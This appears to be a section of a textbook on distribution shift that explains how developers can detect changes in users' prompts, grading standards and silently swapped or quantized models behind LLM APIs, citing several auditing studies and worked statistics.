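The clinic's staff know which model they are running and can check its predictions against diagnoses. A company that builds on a large language model often has neither advantage. It usually reaches the model through an API, a connection to another company's servers, and the provider can change the model without notice. The outputs are open-ended text, and a prompt may have many good answers.

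### Prompts, model and grading standard

Covariate shift and label shift assume that each input comes with a label. For open-ended text, it is clearer to start from the average grade of the responses:

average grade = Σ_x p(x) Σ_r m(r|x) g(x, r)

Here p(x) is the share of users who send prompt x, m(r|x) is the probability that the model answers with response r, and g(x, r) is the grade for that response. A change in p(x) alone resembles covariate shift. A change in g resembles concept shift, for example when a law changes and last year's correct answer becomes wrong. A change in m has no counterpart in the earlier sections, where the deployed model stayed the same.

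A developer can isolate each change by holding the other two fixed:

- To test the model, send it the same prompts at intervals, with the same settings and grading standard.
- To test for a change in use, replay logged prompts from two periods through one fixed model, such as an open-weight model on the developer's own machine.
- To test the grading, grade the same stored responses under the old and new standards.

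Suppose a company's assistant gave acceptable answers to 80% of prompts in January and 69% in June. The share of prompts about code rose from 20% to 50%. The model's success rate on code fell from 64% to 54%, while its success rate on everything else stayed at 84%.

| | January model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| January prompts | 80% | 78% |
| June prompts | 74% | 69% |

If the prompts change first, the prompts account for 6 points of the drop and the model for 5. If the model changes first, the model accounts for 2 points and the prompts for 9. The split depends on the order of the changes, as in any two-part decomposition. If the provider has retired the January model, the company can't run it on the newer prompts to get the 74%, so it can only compute the second split.

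Replay also has limits in conversations, because users write their later prompts in response to the model's earlier answers. A new model can therefore change the prompts too.

Comparing responses depends on deciding which differences matter. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), one participant asked whether stories with different plots were similar if they were all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Tests that compare exact wording, meaning or grades can produce different results for the same model.

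### ChatGPT in 2023

In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code passes tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
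| Code passes tests after removal of other text | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Medical exam questions correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The two rows on code lead to opposite conclusions. The June version wrote better code but put formatting marks around it, although the prompt asked for code only. The marks would break software that runs the response directly, but would hardly bother a person reading it.

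The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour, and argued that the study had found changes only in behaviour. It objected that the study's first version penalized code for its formatting and used only prime numbers in the mathematics test. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 classified nearly every number as prime and the June version classified nearly every number as composite.

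Chen and colleagues' revised test, shown in the table, used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found a large drop. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of composites in Chen and colleagues' range have such a factor. The March version may have labeled these easier composites correctly and answered "prime" by default for the rest. The prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version mostly skipped it, and its responses averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March.

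Random variation between responses can also look like a change in the model. The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of opinion survey questions. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June, so chance cannot account for most of the change.

### Model Equality Testing

Benchmark scores can miss changes that leave accuracy the same. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead tests whether an API's responses have the same distribution as a reference model's. The reference can be a downloaded copy of an open-weight model or the same API at an earlier date.

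They used the MMD with a kernel that compares only responses to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match:

k((x, r), (x′, r′)) = 1{x = x′} × Σᵢ 1{rᵢ = r′ᵢ}

The term rᵢ is the i-th token (a word or part of a word) of the response. For example, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match in three positions. A kernel that counted only identical responses would count few matches, because long responses rarely repeat exactly. The position-matching kernel can miss some differences between distributions, but it needs few samples.

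In simulations, the test compared a full-precision model with altered versions, including watermarked and quantized models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory to run. With 25 prompts, about ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect a switch to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's version of one model, that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit reference. Eleven did, and each audit cost less than $1. The other 20 did not necessarily serve the reference model, because both this rule and comparing characters instead of tokens reduce the test's power. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied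 the test to unofficial resellers, also cautions that passing it does not prove that a reseller serves the model it claims to.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compared one API response with 100 responses from a local copy of the claimed model for each of 100 ordinary user prompts. They scored every response by how highly the local model ranked its tokens, then found where the API's response fell among the local ones. If the API serves the claimed model, these positions, scaled from 0 to 1, are uniformly distributed.

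The score is a test's power averaged over the share of requests that the provider sends to a substitute model, from 0% to 100%. A test whose power never rose above its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05. Both methods in the table used 100 API responses.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
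| Llama, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The rank test has a modest advantage on 4-bit models, but it requires 10,000 local responses, and neither test detects 8-bit models well. The rank test is also less sensitive to trivial formatting differences. One endpoint left out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position. The MMD test flagged that endpoint every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

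Other methods look for changes in a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the prompt "x" and compared the average log probabilities of the possible first tokens. Log probabilities carry much more information than the token itself, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned them.

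Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability. The temperature setting controls how random the responses are. If a small change to the model opens a gap of 0.01 between the two tokens' scores, their odds become 1.01 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 0.01. At very low temperatures, a tiny change can therefore turn a mixture of two answers into a single answer.

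Both studies made small changes to open-weight models, some as small as one step of further training. The AUC here measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Study | Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Model Equality Testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| 2025 | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
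| 2026 | Model Equality Testing, temperature 0 | 0.61 | $2.20 |
| 2026 | Model Equality Testing, temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |
| 2026 | Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The two studies used different models and changes, so small differences between their results mean little, but the savings are very large in both. Hourly monitoring involves 8,760 tests a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. Both studies used much stricter rules for live monitoring.

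The log probability study found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months. The providers that replied would not share details. The border input study found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, which sent requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

### Partial substitution and evasion

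A change may affect only some requests. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded responses from its Claude models. According to the border input study, the faults went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, estimate the share of requests that a substitute answers. They ask for random numbers or strings, because models have different habits when they try to be random, and train a classifier to recognize responses that are unusual for the claimed model. If f is the share of unusual responses now, a the share from the claimed model and b the share from the substitute, then

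substituted share = (f − a) / (b − a)

This is the formula used to estimate prevalence from the clinic's flag rate. If a is 5%, b is 65% and f is 23%, the substitute answers 30% of requests. When the substitute's true share was 30%, the test had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that the calibration data showed to be distinguishable. If the auditor has not sampled the substitute model, b is unknown and the method gives only a lower bound on the substitute's share.

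A dishonest provider could recognize the audit prompts and send only those to the claimed model. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that this defeats any fixed public set of prompts, and that keeping the set secret only delays the problem. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognize, but they did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

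### Different or worse

An endpoint can differ from its reference for innocent reasons, such as different hardware. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model as different, and attributed the differences to quantization and low-level software. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reports that its test can reject an endpoint that serves the right model only because the settings changed.

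Wu and colleagues collected 600 one-token responses from each of seven providers of a DeepSeek model. The official service matched the reference and all six third-party services differed from it, but the size of the difference was only weakly related to accuracy on difficult science questions. Gao and colleagues found a moderate relationship on coding problems, where the distance between two endpoints explained 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. A detected difference is therefore a reason to check quality, but it does not establish that quality has fallen. The pathology model, similarly, kept its performance at the hospital with the larger input shift.

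For that check, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which compares two models' answers to the same questions. If the new model gets b questions wrong that the old one got right, and c questions right that the old one got wrong, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model's accuracy on the same 1,000 questions falls by two points. If the drop comes from 60 new errors and 40 corrections, McNemar's statistic is 4.0, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If it comes from 110 new errors and 90 corrections, the statistic is 2.0, so the drop could easily be chance.

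If a language model grades the tested model's responses, the grader's inconsistency adds noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this noise by grading the same responses twice, and measures the tested model's randomness by collecting two independent sets of responses. This separates both kinds of noise from real differences between models. These measurements do not detect whether the grader has become consistently stricter. Detecting that requires grading old responses again.

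### Changes in users' prompts

To test whether prompts have changed, a developer can convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The developer can then run an MMD test or use the closely related energy distance:

2 E‖X − Z‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Z − Z′‖

X and X′ are embeddings of old prompts, and Z and Z′ are embeddings of new ones. The distance is zero if the old and new embeddings have the same distribution. The p-value comes from a permutation test that shuffles prompts between the old and new sets, keeping each user's prompts together. An embedding that captures topic well may not reflect a change in the requested format, in which case the test would not detect it.

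*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to responses to fixed prompts. Its monitoring tool makes 800 short requests per test. In the authors' own trials, the tool detected changes of model, version, software and quantization at the next test, but took 18 tests to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. These results are encouraging for embeddings, but they do not measure power on users' prompts, which vary much more than responses to a fixed set.

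A significant distance also doesn't show what changed. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) proposes searching for a description, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of one set of texts than the other. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) instead compares texts on attributes chosen in advance, such as formal language or technical references. Chosen attributes are easier to test, but they can miss a change nobody expected.

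A plausible description still needs to be checked on prompts that weren't used to find it. The judge that decides whether a description fits each prompt also makes errors. In the company's data, "asks about code" is true of 20% of January prompts and 50% of June prompts. A judge that labels 90% of code prompts and 10% of other prompts as code would give 26% and 50%, a rise of 24 points instead of 30. If the judge's error rates changed between the two months, the measured share could rise even if the true share did not.

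Descriptions can also help explain a drop in quality. Grouping the company's prompts by whether they ask about code would show that such prompts have become more common and that the June model handles them worse. But there is little evidence for this use. The API studies described here test whether a model has changed, and none measures how much of a quality drop in real traffic comes from each of the prompts, the model and the grading standard. The replay design can do this in principle, but these studies do not establish how reliable it is in practice.
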